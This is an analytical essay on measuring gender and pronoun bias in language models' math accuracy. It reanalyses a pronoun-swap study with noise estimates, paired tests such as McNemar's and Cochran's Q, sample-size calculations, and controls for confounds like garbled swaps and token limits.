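Three tests come close to the missing comparison. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* balanced men's and women's names across seven regional and national groups and found some bias by gender, but its questions are about logic rather than math. Shafiei and colleagues used math problems with blanks for the people, but filled them with phrases such as "a woman" instead of names. Shan and colleagues replaced the names with pronouns.

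A direct test would need no new technology. It could work like this:

1. Choose 100 problems with one named character, and change the pronouns along with the name so that the two never clash.
2. Choose 50 men's names and 50 women's names in pairs matched for frequency, number of tokens and ethnicity.
3. Put every name into every problem, which makes 10,000 prompts.
4. Compare swaps between genders, such as Mark to Maria, with swaps within a gender, such as Mark to Paul.

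Swaps within a gender serve as the control. If changing Mark to Maria changes the model's answer no more often than changing Mark to Paul, then gender has no effect beyond that of changing the name. Both problems in every comparison have been altered, so a model's memory of the original can't help it more on one than the other.

The test needs many names because accuracy varies from name to name for reasons unrelated to gender. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. One man's name and one woman's name would then typically differ by almost 3 points by chance. With 50 names of each gender, the two averages would typically differ by only about 0.4 points. Testing the same pair of names on thousands of extra problems would not help, because it would only measure the difference between those two names more precisely.

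Nayeem and Rafiei's method is a good starting point for matching names, since they also matched for length, spelling and how strongly people associate a name with a group. The token counts have to come from the model being tested, because tokenizers differ widely. DeepSeek's keeps about 5,000 of the Florida names as single tokens, while that of Aya, a multilingual model, keeps about 20,000. The problems should also be hard enough that changing a name could change the result.

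Matching names can also hide a real disadvantage. If models do worse with split names, and women's names split more often, then women are worse off in practice, but a matched comparison won't show it. It shows only whether gender itself affects accuracy, which a developer needs to know to fix the model. A comparison that uses names as often as they occur in real life shows whether problems about women get more wrong answers for any reason, which is more useful to a pupil with a homework problem about Emilee. The tester could use the same 10,000 prompts for both comparisons by adding a sample of unmatched names.

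## The case that the measured gaps are mostly noise

A model unaffected by gender would still score below 1 on PE, because by chance it would solve a few more problems with some pronouns than with others. The size of the drop depends on the model's accuracy and the number of problems, both of which Shan and colleagues published. Most of the real scores are close to what chance alone would produce.

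### What a gender-blind model would score

Suppose a model has the same chance p of solving every problem, whatever the pronoun, and each answer is independent of the others. Its accuracy on n problems then varies between pronouns like the share of heads in n tosses of a weighted coin. The standard deviation of that share is √(p(1 − p) / n). Dividing it by the mean accuracy, p, gives the coefficient of variation:

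CV ≈ √((1 − p) / (n × p))

If a model's true accuracy is 80% for every pronoun (p = 0.80) and each pronoun is tested on 100 problems (n = 100), sampling noise alone gives a coefficient of variation (CV) of √(0.20 / 80) = 0.05, so PE is 1 / 1.05 = 0.95. A 14-point accuracy penalty on one pronoun would produce the same score.

The table compares the published scores with those that chance would produce. The spread of only eleven accuracies varies by chance, so the brackets give the range in which about 95 percent of gender-blind models would score. The four-run column assumes that the tester averages four runs, giving 400 answers per pronoun. The chance figures are all calculated from the formula and do not appear in the paper.

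| Model | Mean accuracy | Luck alone, one run | Luck alone, four runs | Published PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.92 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.92 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.95 (0.94–0.97) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.94 (0.93–0.97) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
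| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | 0.94 (0.93–0.97) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.94 (0.92–0.97) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.94 (0.92–0.97) | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.15 | 0.81 (0.75–0.89) | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.80 (0.75–0.88) | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.14 | 0.80 (0.75–0.88) | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | 0.02 | 0.59 (0.51–0.72) | 0.74 | 0.53 |

In the single-run results, nine of the 13 models score within the range expected from chance, and the two best models score slightly above it. The order expected from chance also closely matches the published ranking, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order.

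This weakens one argument for the capability view. Shan and colleagues take the higher scores of stronger models as a sign that reasoning ability makes models fairer, but models that all ignored gender would show the same pattern. The scores of 0.99 mean that the best two models had only small gaps, but they don't show that these models treat pronouns more equally than weaker ones do.

Vicuna and Zephyr are the exceptions. Chance alone on a single run would produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points across pronouns for each model, but the published figures imply 7.5 for Vicuna and 6.4 for Zephyr. Those gaps are clearly too large for independent chance variation, yet Shan and colleagues attribute them, along with other models' differences, to noise. The cause could still be something other than gender. For instance, if all the "xe" prompts happened to share one unhelpful set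 of worked examples, accuracy on "xe" would drop for a reason unrelated to the pronoun.

If the published scores are averages of all four runs, chance would produce only half as much variation, and GPT-4o, Qwen 3, LLaMA 2 and GPT-2 would join Vicuna and Zephyr in varying more than chance can easily explain. Shan and colleagues do not say whether the scores are averages or come from single runs. GPT-2's scores suggest single runs. Their standard deviation of 1.8 points is close to the 1.4 that chance would produce with one run but far above the 0.7 for four, and a model that solves 2 problems in 100 can hardly have large real differences between pronouns.

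### Shared problems make the noise smaller

The formula overestimates how much the gaps vary by chance because it treats every answer as independent. In the PE test, all eleven pronouns appear in the same 100 problems. If those problems happen to be hard, they lower accuracy with both "he" and "xe", and the difference between the two accuracies doesn't change.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance in a model's score into two parts, one from the choice of problems and one from the randomness of the model's answers. In one of his examples, the model's chance of solving a problem is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a third of the variance comes from the choice of problems and two thirds from the answers. When both pronoun versions use the same problems, only the randomness of the answers can create a gap between them by chance.

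For strong models, the reduction can be larger. Suppose a model always solves 84 of the 100 problems and has an even chance on the other 16, for an average accuracy of 92 percent. Its accuracy would vary by chance between pronouns with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, instead of the 2.7 from the formula, and its PE would be 0.98 instead of 0.97. If it always solved the same 92 problems and always failed the other eight, chance would create no gaps and PE would be 1.

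Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) found signs of this effect in GSM-Symbolic, for which Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 versions of the same 100 problems. Accuracy varied less between versions than it would if the results were independent draws, and they suggest this is because the versions share templates. GPT-4o's standard deviation, for example, was 1.9 points, while independent draws would give 2.2.

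Shared problems therefore help explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 scored above the range expected from chance. They also weaken the case for noise for models in the middle of the table. Qwen 3's PE of 0.94 is what independent chance on one run would produce, but if the real noise is smaller, something else must account for part of the variation.

### The correction by Lum, Zhang and Bower

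Lum and colleagues proved that limited data make groups look more unequal than they are, and by how much. Their proof concerns the variance, the square of the standard deviation, across K groups:

1. Each observed accuracy is the true accuracy plus a random error. The error is zero on average, but its square is not, so the expected square of an observed accuracy is the square of the true one plus the variance of the error.
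2. The mean of the K observed accuracies also contains error. Because the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the mean has only 1/K of the error variance of a single accuracy.
3. The variance compares each accuracy with the mean. Combining the first two steps and dividing by K − 1, as the usual sample variance does, leaves exactly one full share of error variance.

On average, the observed variance equals the true variance between groups plus the average error variance. Errors sometimes push two accuracies together and sometimes apart, but these effects don't cancel because variance uses squared distances.

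Lum and colleagues correct for noise by subtracting the error variance from the observed variance, and they set the result to zero if it is negative. They estimate the error variance for each group as accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n. GPT-4o's standard deviation of 3.3 points is a variance of about 11 squared points. At its accuracy of 0.80, the error variance on 100 problems is 0.80 × 0.20 / 100 = 0.0016, or 16 squared points. Since 11 − 16 is negative, the corrected estimate of GPT-4o's true differences between pronouns is zero.

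If each pronoun had 400 independent answers, the error variance would be 4 squared points. Subtracting that would leave a variance of 7 squared points, or a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. Vicuna's variance is about 57 squared points. Chance variation in a single run accounts for 12 of those, so its corrected standard deviation is still 6.7 points.

The correction suits groups made up of different people, such as users of different ages, because the groups' errors are independent. In the PE test, it subtracts too much because all pronouns share part of the error. The zero for GPT-4o therefore means its published score is not evidence of unequal treatment, but real differences could still exist. Rerunning the same prompt would give a better estimate of the noise.

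A margin of error for PE could also mislead if a tester calculates it with the *bootstrap*, a common method that redraws the results at random many times and recalculates the score each time. Each redraw adds random variation to what is already in the results. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 simulations, the bootstrap's 95 percent intervals never included zero, even with the correction above. When they corrected for both sources of random variation, 99.7 percent of the intervals included zero. PE depends on the same spread between groups, so an ordinary bootstrap would tend to produce an interval that excludes zero even for a model whose accuracy is unaffected by gender.

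### Flips that happen by chance

Chance can also make a model solve one version of a problem and fail another, which can look like hidden sensitivity to the pronoun. Suppose each problem has eleven versions, and a model has a 98 percent chance of solving each one, whatever the pronoun. The chance that it solves all eleven is 0.98¹¹, or about 80 percent. Out of 100 such problems, about 20 would include at least one failure, and a reader could mistake all 20 for signs that the pronoun matters. In about four, the model would solve only one of the "he" and "she" versions.

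Gemini 2.0 Flash solved more than 80 of its 100 problems in all eleven pronoun versions, which is compatible with gender having no effect on its accuracy. The result also suggests that its errors are concentrated in a few problems. If it had an independent 92 percent chance of solving each version of every problem, it would have solved only about 40 problems in all eleven versions.

A model's verdicts can flip without any change of wording. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave Anthropic's Opus 5 the same 18 flawed items twice and counted how often it rejected them. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but its verdict was the same on only 11 items. The other seven changed in both directions, which kept the totals close. On 18 matching items without a flaw, its verdict never changed, so the instability was confined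 to the harder judgments.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, but not all. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 test questions at temperature zero, with the same command and hardware. The result changed on 1.3 percent of the questions. Changing the hardware or software raised this to between 2.4 and 2.8 percent. This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the model's choice of the next word.

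A temperature of zero can also make a small effect look large. If a pronoun lowers the model's chance of solving a problem from 51 to 49 percent, repeated sampling would show a 2-point difference on that problem. At temperature zero, the same change could take the model from always solving the problem to never solving it. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise and recommends running each problem several times instead.

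### Testing two pronouns problem by problem

A flip occurs when a model solves one variant of a problem but not the other. A single flip means little, but many more flips in one direction than in the other are evidence of a real gap. McNemar's test, which Karim and colleagues used on their adapted problems, measures this imbalance. It is a *paired test*, which compares the two variants of each problem instead of only the averages.

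Suppose that, of 100 problems, a model solves six only with "he" and two only with "xe". The test leaves out the other 92 because the model got the same result with both pronouns. If the pronoun made no difference, the eight flips would be like coin tosses, so the test calculates how often eight tosses would split at least as unevenly as 6 to 2.

- Eight tosses have 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences.
- Six heads can occur in 28 ways, seven in 8 ways and eight in 1 way, which makes 37.
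- An equally uneven split in favor of tails can also occur in 37 ways.
- The probability is therefore 74 / 256 = 0.29.

A 4-point gap on 100 problems is weak evidence if it comes from eight flipped answers, six in one direction and two in the other. Luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven 29 percent of the time. This probability, the *p-value*, is far above the usual cutoff of 5 percent. With eight flips, even a 7-to-1 split has a p-value of 0.07, and only an 8-to-0 split falls below the cutoff.

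When there are many flips, the tester can use a shortcut and square the difference between the two counts, then divide by their sum. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact calculation below 25 flips and a version of this shortcut at 25 or more.

Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided version of McNemar's test to check whether compressing a model makes it less accurate. Their results show why the direction of flips matters more than their number. Two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B flipped on almost the same share of questions, 8.7 and 9.0 percent. One stayed as accurate as before because its flips balanced out, but the other flipped more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 points, far more than chance could explain on so many questions.

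Comparing all eleven pronouns in pairs would take 55 McNemar tests, and at the 5 percent cutoff luck alone would produce two or three significant results. *Cochran's Q*, an extension of McNemar's test to more than two groups, tests all the pronouns at once. It compares how much the number of solved problems varies across pronouns with how much it would vary if each problem's successes fell on random pronouns. As in McNemar's test, problems that the model solves or fails in every version don't affect the result. With eleven pronouns, a Q above about 18.3 is significant at the 5 percent level.

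A significant Q would show that accuracy differs between some pronouns, but not which ones. The tester could then compare each pronoun with "he", using a stricter cutoff to allow for the ten comparisons. Shan and colleagues need no new data for this, because they have already recorded which versions each model solved.

The four runs give 400 answers per pronoun but cover only 100 problems, and a model that struggles with a problem on one run will probably struggle with it on the next. Treating the 400 answers as 400 separate problems would make the result look more certain than it is. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each problem and then comparing the averages problem by problem.

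### How many problems a test needs

The smallest gap a test can detect also depends on the share of problems that flip. Kübler and colleagues show that if there is no real gap, the variance of the measured gap is the flip rate divided by the number of problems. With 100 problems and a flip rate of 6 percent, the standard error (the typical random error) is √(0.06 / 100) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

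A test should have a good chance of finding a gap that exists. By a common convention, it should find the gap 80 percent of the time and raise a false alarm only 5 percent of the time. Miller's formula for this requires the real gap to be about 2.8 times the standard error. Here that is 2.8 × 2.4, or about 7 points. (A real gap of 7 points would itself push the flip rate above 6 percent, so the true threshold is somewhat higher.)

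Turning the formula around gives the number of problems that a test needs for a given gap:

n ≈ 7.85 × flip rate / gap²

For a 2-point gap and a flip rate of 6 percent, this is 7.85 × 0.06 / 0.0004, or about 1,200 problems.

| Share of problems that flip | Gap that 100 problems can detect | Problems needed for a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | about 7 points | about 1,200 |
| 10% | about 9 points | about 2,000 |
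| 20% | about 13 points | about 3,900 |

The PE test has too few problems to detect the gaps that seem most likely in strong models. If a model were 3 points less accurate with "xe" than with "he", a single run on 100 problems would usually miss the difference.

Pairing the problems already makes much smaller gaps detectable. For a model that solves 92 percent of problems, the smallest detectable gap on 100 problems is about 7 points with pairing, compared with about 11 if a tester compares only the average accuracies. Pairing requires no extra data because it uses the same answers.

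Averaging the answers to each prompt over all four runs would also help. If the flips are random, it halves the standard error and lowers the detectable gap from 7 points to about 3.4. It helps less if the pronoun affects individual problems, with "xe" making some harder and others easier. More runs would measure those effects more precisely, but telling whether they cancel out in general would require more problems.

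*evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, warns that a 2-point difference between two models is often within the noise even on a few thousand questions. It re-analyzed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the differences between neighboring models were not statistically significant. Two different models usually disagree on more questions than one model does on two versions of the same problems, so a gender swap test can detect a difference of the same size with fewer questions.

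### The re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic

In the well-known but debated GSM-Symbolic paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that most of the 25 models they tested did worse when the problems had new names and numbers. They judged many of the drops by whether the original accuracy was more than one standard deviation from the average on the new versions, which is not a significance test.

Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately, using only the published averages. Three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Chance could explain the differences for the other 21. However, the researchers could not run a paired test because they lacked results for individual problems.

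In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and analyzed the results with a *mixed model*, a statistical method that estimates a separate difficulty for each of the 100 original problems. They used it to test whether a new version of a problem changes the odds of a right answer beyond what that difficulty predicts. The separate estimates matter because a language model's answers to 50 versions of one problem are not independent.

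Accuracy changed significantly in eight of the 20 models, more than the one false positive expected on average from 20 tests at the 5 percent level. But this is far from the general decline that Mirzadeh and colleagues described, and the count has not yet been corrected for the number of models tested.

Larger numbers explain some of the remaining changes in accuracy. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the new versions of the problems tended to be larger than those in the originals. In a template that Ivanova and colleagues examined, the original total was 62, while the new totals ranged from 100 to 500. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder even when a model sets up the problem correctly. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

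The format of the worked examples also mattered. Długosz and colleagues rewrote them in four other styles, such as plain sentences or short computer programs. For five of the eight models, the difference between original and new problems was no longer significant in any of the four. A gap that appears with only one style of prompt may still be real, but it is weak evidence of how the model treats such problems in general. Shan and colleagues used one style for the PE test.

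The re-analysis supports the noise view mainly as an example of how a wide spread in accuracy between versions of 100 problems can shrink to a few significant differences, some with ordinary causes. It is not direct evidence about gender, and it covers only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Długosz and colleagues also found differences in Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, a small model trained for math, for which they had no better explanation than patterns memorized from the training data.

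### Why a missing gap does not show equality

The noise argument is much stronger as a criticism of claims that a model is biased than as evidence that models are fair, because a test that would usually miss a 3-point gap can't rule one out.

The model with six flips in favor of "he" and two in favor of "xe" has a measured gap of 4 points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. The true gap could be anything from 1.5 points in favor of "xe" to 9.5 points in favor of "he", so the result is compatible with both equality and a serious disadvantage for "xe". Even if the flips had split evenly, three each way, a gap of almost 5 points in either direction would remain possible.

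To show equality, a tester has to assume that a meaningful gap exists unless the data show otherwise. In an *equivalence test*, the tester first decides how large a gap would matter, say 2 points, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If the true gap is zero and 6 percent of problems flip, the test needs about 1,300 problems to succeed 80 percent of the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such tests to check whether a model's behavior has changed. It also compares two samples from the same unchanged model to check for false positives.

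Lum and colleagues, whose correction makes gaps look smaller, also warn that small measured differences do not guarantee that a system is fair.

Small gaps can also add up to good evidence if they point the same way in many models. A 2-point disadvantage for "xe" is weak evidence in one model, but chance would be unlikely to produce it in nearly every model. Shan and colleagues write that their strongest models handle "xe", "ze" and "thon" with a "minimal drop in accuracy". If most of the 22 models show such a drop, it may be real even though no single model's result is significant. Readers could check this with each model's eleven accuracies, but not with PE.

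On GSM-Symbolic, Ivanova and colleagues found a significant decline in accuracy in only three individual models, but they found some evidence of a general decline when they considered models together. Because results from related models are not independent, they first chose one model from each family, which reduced the 25 models to seven. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, for example, come from the same developer and probably learned from similar text, so they may share the same weakness.

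The same caution would apply to counting pronoun gaps across models. If seven unrelated models were all less accurate with "xe" than with "he", the p-value would be 0.016. If only six of the seven were, it would be 0.125, which is not significant. The models are also tested on the same 100 problems, so a few sentences that read badly with "xe" could lower accuracy in every model. Repeating the count on new problems would show whether the pronoun or those sentences caused the gap.

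## Whether a pronoun swap changes only gender

A statistically significant gap in accuracy between "he" and "xe" prompts would show that one set is harder for the model, but not that gender is the reason. Swapping a pronoun can also make a sentence harder to read or give it a second meaning.

### The problem in which "vi sells vir back"

The math prompt that confused DeepSeek R1 in the test by Shan and colleagues appears entirely in lower case. Every month "jack" buys 3 books, which cost $20 apiece, and when the year is over "vi sells vir back" for $500. To find the loss, a reader has to work out four things:

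1. "Vi" is a person. In lower case it could also be a typing error or the Roman numeral for six.
2. That person is Jack, although "Jack" usually goes with "he".
3. "Vir" means the books.
4. Jack bought books for 12 months, and the $500 is for all of them together.

The first two steps are needed with almost any neopronoun. The third is needed because "them" was apparently replaced with "vir", the object form of "vi", so the sentence means roughly "he sells him back". The fourth is the actual math problem, which is the same whatever the pronoun.

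The sentence is even stranger to a reader who knows all the pronoun's forms. If Jack were selling himself, the word would be "virself", so that reader should conclude that Jack is selling someone else. It was therefore reasonable for R1 to spend so long on "vi", and the example is poor evidence that a nonbinary character makes the model worse at arithmetic.

If the swap worked the same way for every pronoun, it damaged some versions more than others. "He sells him back" and "she sells her back" are also wrong, though the words are familiar. "Ey sells em back" looks like a casual spelling of "them", so a model may read it correctly by accident. The "they" version keeps "them", which still means the books. One faulty problem can change a pronoun's accuracy by only a point, but Shan and colleagues don't describe checking the 1,100 prompts for such faults.

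Models also differ in how they handle apparent mistakes. R1 questioned the "his" in the prompt about Sophia, while Claude 4 Sonnet wrote "her" and continued. A test of pronoun use counts Claude's correction as an error, but the same behavior would help in the book problem, because a model that reads "vir" as "them" without questioning it can go on to the calculation.

### What changes along with the gender

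The faulty "vir" is one of several side effects that a swap can have.

| Side effect | Example | Pronouns affected |
|---|---|---|
| The name disappears | "Mark buys" becomes "Xe buys" | all eleven |
| The new word is unfamiliar or has another meaning | "e" is also a mathematical constant, and "cos", the possessive of "co", also stands for cosine | neopronouns |
| The text takes more tokens | "xyr" instead of "his" | mostly neopronouns |
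| The verb no longer agrees | "They buys 4 boxes" | "they" |
| The number of people becomes unclear | "They buy 4 boxes" | "they" |
| Another word changes by mistake | "sells them back" becomes "sells vir back" | all except "they" |

Losing the name affects every version, but it probably matters more when the pronoun is unfamiliar. A reader who has seen "Mark" can guess that "xe" refers to him, but when the problem opens with "Xe buys 4 boxes", only the grammar suggests that "xe" is a person. Shan and colleagues don't mention adjusting verbs to match the pronouns, so some of the "they" prompts may be ungrammatical.

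Swapping "he" for "she" avoids most of these side effects, so an accuracy gap between them is easier to interpret than one between "he" and "xe".

The swap can also fail to convey the gender the tester intended. In the pronoun-use test, Zephyr, LLaMA 2 and Phi-3 often replaced "vi" with "she", while GPT-2 and Gemma 2 often replaced "ae", "co" and "thon" with "he". If a model treats "vi" as an odd spelling of "she", it is in effect solving a problem about a woman, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how it treats nonbinary characters.

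### When "they" changes the answer

Singular "they" is familiar, but it can change the quantity that a problem asks for. Here is an invented example:

> Mark runs a lemonade stand with two friends. Mark earns $10 a day, and each friend earns $6 a day. How much does he earn in 5 days?

The answer is 5 × 10 = $50. With "they", the question becomes "How much do they earn in 5 days?" If "they" means Mark, the answer is still $50. If it means all three people, the answer is 5 × (10 + 6 + 6) = $110. Many readers would choose $110, and a tester who kept the original answer key would mark them wrong. Accuracy would then be lower for "they" because the question had changed.

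The ambiguity doesn't affect the pencil problem, because 33 pencils are left whether one person or a whole family buys 48 and gives 15 away. It matters mainly when a problem mentions other people or gives an amount per person. The PE test's one-name filter still lets through problems that mention unnamed friends and brothers.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) tested how well people and language models distinguish the meanings of "they" in 174 examples from Reddit comments. In each example, "they" was plural, generic (as in "any expert worth their salt"), or specific, meaning one particular person. A math problem with its pronoun swapped to "they" uses the specific kind.

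The best model, Kimi K3, classified 94.5 percent of the examples correctly, compared with 86.2 percent for a majority vote of the human annotators with a language background. Kimi K3 was significantly less accurate on the specific singular "they" than on the plural, while the more accurate human annotators showed little or no difference. It was still about as accurate as those annotators on the specific singular. Strong models can therefore usually recognize singular "they", but less accurately than the plural.

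Math problems could be harder than these comments in that some, like the lemonade question, stay ambiguous even in context. Hartmann left out such examples. Hartmann cites evidence that models tend to answer questions about what a pronoun refers to without first checking whether the text is ambiguous. Because a math prompt calls for a single number, a model may be even less likely to point out that there are two readings.

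A tester could check whether the ambiguity of "they" lowers accuracy by sorting the problems into those where a plural reading changes the answer and those where it doesn't. If accuracy with "they" is lower only in the first set, ambiguity is the likely cause.

### The token limit and the missing baseline

Some models did much worse in the PE test than on similar problems elsewhere. GPT-4o solved 80 percent, but it averaged 94.9 percent when Mirzadeh and colleagues gave it GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 85 percent, compared with 98 percent of the original English problems used by Xu and colleagues. These differences of 13 to 15 points are larger than most of the likely gaps between pronouns. Some of the difference may come from the choice of problems, which weren't identical, but the test itself may also have lowered accuracy for every pronoun.

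The 200-token limit is one possible cause. It might cut off a solution to the pencil problem after "4 × 12 = 48". A scoring program that takes the last number in the text would then record 48 as the answer, and the cutoff would look like a reasoning error.

Such a limit can also create an accuracy gap between pronouns. Suppose a solution mentions the character six times, and each mention takes one more token with "xe" than with "he". A solution of 197 tokens would grow to 203, and its ending would be cut off. If 3 percent of correct solutions were that close to the limit, accuracy with "xe" could fall by 3 points even though the model's reasoning was just as good. A sentence about whether "vi" is a typo would use far more tokens.

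Shan and colleagues do not report how many answers reached the limit. Counting them for each pronoun would show whether neopronouns had more, and rerunning the test with a much higher limit would show whether the cutoffs affected the results.

The paper also doesn't report accuracy on the 100 unmodified problems under the same conditions, so the cause of GPT-4o's low score is unclear. If GPT-4o solved 95 of the originals, then the swap lowered accuracy by about 15 points, even with "he", and the missing names or faulty sentences would be the most likely causes. If it solved only 80, the cause would be the token limit, the high temperature, the scoring or the choice of problems.

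### Adding one change at a time

A better test would start from the original problem and add one change at a time. The accuracies in this table are hypothetical.

| Version | Beginning of the problem | What is new | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mark buys 4 boxes | nothing | 95% |
| Common pronoun | He buys 4 boxes | the name is gone | 93% |
| Invented word | Zib buys 4 boxes | the word is unfamiliar | 88% |
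| Neopronoun | Xe buys 4 boxes | the word is a real neopronoun | 87% |

Here the gap between "he" and "xe" is 6 points. The invented word accounts for 5 of them, so the model's response to a nonbinary character accounts for at most 1. Without the comparison to the invented word, a reader might attribute all 6 points to gender.

"Zib" serves as a null control, as the random strings did in Yin and Huang's persona test. It should have as many tokens as "xe" and a full set of forms, such as "zibs" for "xyr". But a model may read "Zib" as a name, which would make the problem easier. Since people do coin new pronouns, a model may also read "Zib" as a neopronoun, and then the comparison would subtract part of the effect the tester wants to measure.

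Another approach avoids pronouns. The problem could begin with "Alex is nonbinary", "Alex is a woman" or "Alex is left-handed", and then use the name throughout. Every word would be familiar, and the left-handed version would be the null control.

The drawback is that an irrelevant statement about gender makes the prompt look like a test for bias, which may affect how models respond. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) examined which pronouns six open models preferred for people described by physical traits, such as long hair. When the prompt mentioned gender or looked more like a test, the models generally shifted toward "they" and away from "he". Small changes to prompts from earlier studies often changed or even reversed the measured bias. The study measured pronoun choice, so the effect on arithmetic could be much smaller. Comparing "nonbinary" with "a woman"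 and "a man" would help, because all three statements draw attention to gender.

### Subtracting the changes that names cause

*Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) used a similar control for names when testing whether models could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Its 1,002 passages came from fiction, and each had two men, two women and a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either person of the matching gender. In one passage, Maria suggests that Julia has taken a fancy to Herbert, and "he" tells her to mind her own business. The model has to work out that "he" is Tom, the other man in the passage.

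Each passage has four versions. Two keep the original genders, but in the second the men trade names with each other and so do the women. The other two reverse all the genders, again with two arrangements of the names. A result is 1 if the model identifies the right person and 0 if it doesn't. Call the results r₁ and r₂ for the original genders, and s₁ and s₂ for the reversed ones. The calculation has three steps:

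1. Measure inconsistency across genders: I_across = (|r₁ − s₁| + |r₁ − s₂| + |r₂ − s₁| + |r₂ − s₂|) / 4.
2. Measure inconsistency within genders: I_within = (|r₁ − r₂| + |s₁ − s₂|) / 2.
3. Average each over all the passages and subtract: ΔI = I_across − I_within.

If a model succeeds on both original versions and fails both reversed ones, I_across is 1 and I_within is 0, so the passage contributes 1 to the average. If it fails only one of the four, I_across and I_within are both 0.5 and the passage contributes 0, since the names could explain that failure as well as gender could. Random errors cancel out on average because they are equally likely to appear in both kinds of comparison.

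Xie and colleagues applied the measure to four older language models.

| Model | Inconsistency across genders | Inconsistency within genders | ΔI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 20.8% | 16.0% | 4.8 points |
| BERT-large | 12.6% | 10.3% | 2.3 points |
| SpanBERT-base | 13.6% | 11.1% | 2.5 points |
| SpanBERT-large | 7.5% | 6.0% | 1.5 points |

All four differences were statistically significant, so gender did affect these models. But the inconsistency across genders was four to five and a half times as large as ΔI, so counting every changed result as a gender effect would have greatly overstated the effect. For BERT-large, average accuracy understated it, because the scores for men and women differed by only 0.5 points, which was not significant.

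The study also shows that comparing a model's accuracy for men and women on different texts can be misleading. On an older set of passages from Wikipedia, SpanBERT-large was 5.3 points more accurate for men. On the original fiction passages alone, it was 3.2 points more accurate for women. On all four versions of each passage, which put men and women in the same situations, it was 1.9 points more accurate for men.

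The method would suit a comparison of Mark and Maria in math problems, because each gender has many common names to swap. It works less well for pronouns, because "he" has no equally common masculine alternative. Researchers could swap "xe" with "ze", and if results changed as often as they did between "he" and "xe", gender would explain little. But if results changed more often between "he" and "xe", the reason could be either gender or unfamiliarity, because "xe" and "ze" are both rare. A test of neopronouns would therefore still need the invented word.

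### Unequal service and learned bias

People who use neopronouns could object to subtracting the effect of unfamiliar words. If an AI tutor makes more mistakes in problems about a friend who goes by "xe", the pupil gets worse help, whether the cause is the friend's gender or a rare word. The objection is right about the quality of service, so a measure of what users experience should include the effect of unfamiliar words.

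However, the objection doesn't apply to every gap. Gaps caused by faulty pronoun swaps or limits on answer length may exist only in the test. A pupil who knows the pronoun wouldn't write "vi sells vir back" about books, and a tutor with room for a full solution wouldn't stop in the middle of a calculation.

| Cause of the lower accuracy | Do users get worse answers? | Is it evidence of learned gender bias? |
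|---|---|---|
| The swap garbled the sentence | Rarely, since few people would write it | No |
| The token limit cut off the solution | Only if the product has a similar limit | No |
| The pronoun is rare or takes more tokens | Yes | Not by itself |
| The model reads "they" as plural | Yes, if the user means one person | Not by itself |
| The model responds to the character's gender | Yes | Yes |

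Shan and colleagues attribute the discrepancies they found to "persistent, learned biases". The math results don't establish this, because the test can't separate the causes in the table.

Some people would also call the third and fourth causes bias. Neopronouns are rare in training text partly because few writers use them, and a model trained on that text inherits the imbalance. That is a reasonable use of the term, but the causes still need different remedies. If the pronoun itself is the problem, an opening sentence explaining that "xe" is a pronoun for one person might close the gap. If the model responds to the character's gender, the explanation wouldn't help and could even widen the gap.

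More varied training text might help with both. Xie and colleagues retrained their four models on additional text that swapped men's and women's names and other gendered words. ΔI fell from 1.5–4.8 points to 0.2–1.9, and accuracy on the test rose slightly. Their data covered only men and women, but a developer could try the same method with neopronouns.

Models could still harm users even if their accuracy were equal across pronouns. Shan and colleagues warn that misgendering can have psychological and social consequences, and a tutor that calls the friend "he" can cause them even when its answer is correct.
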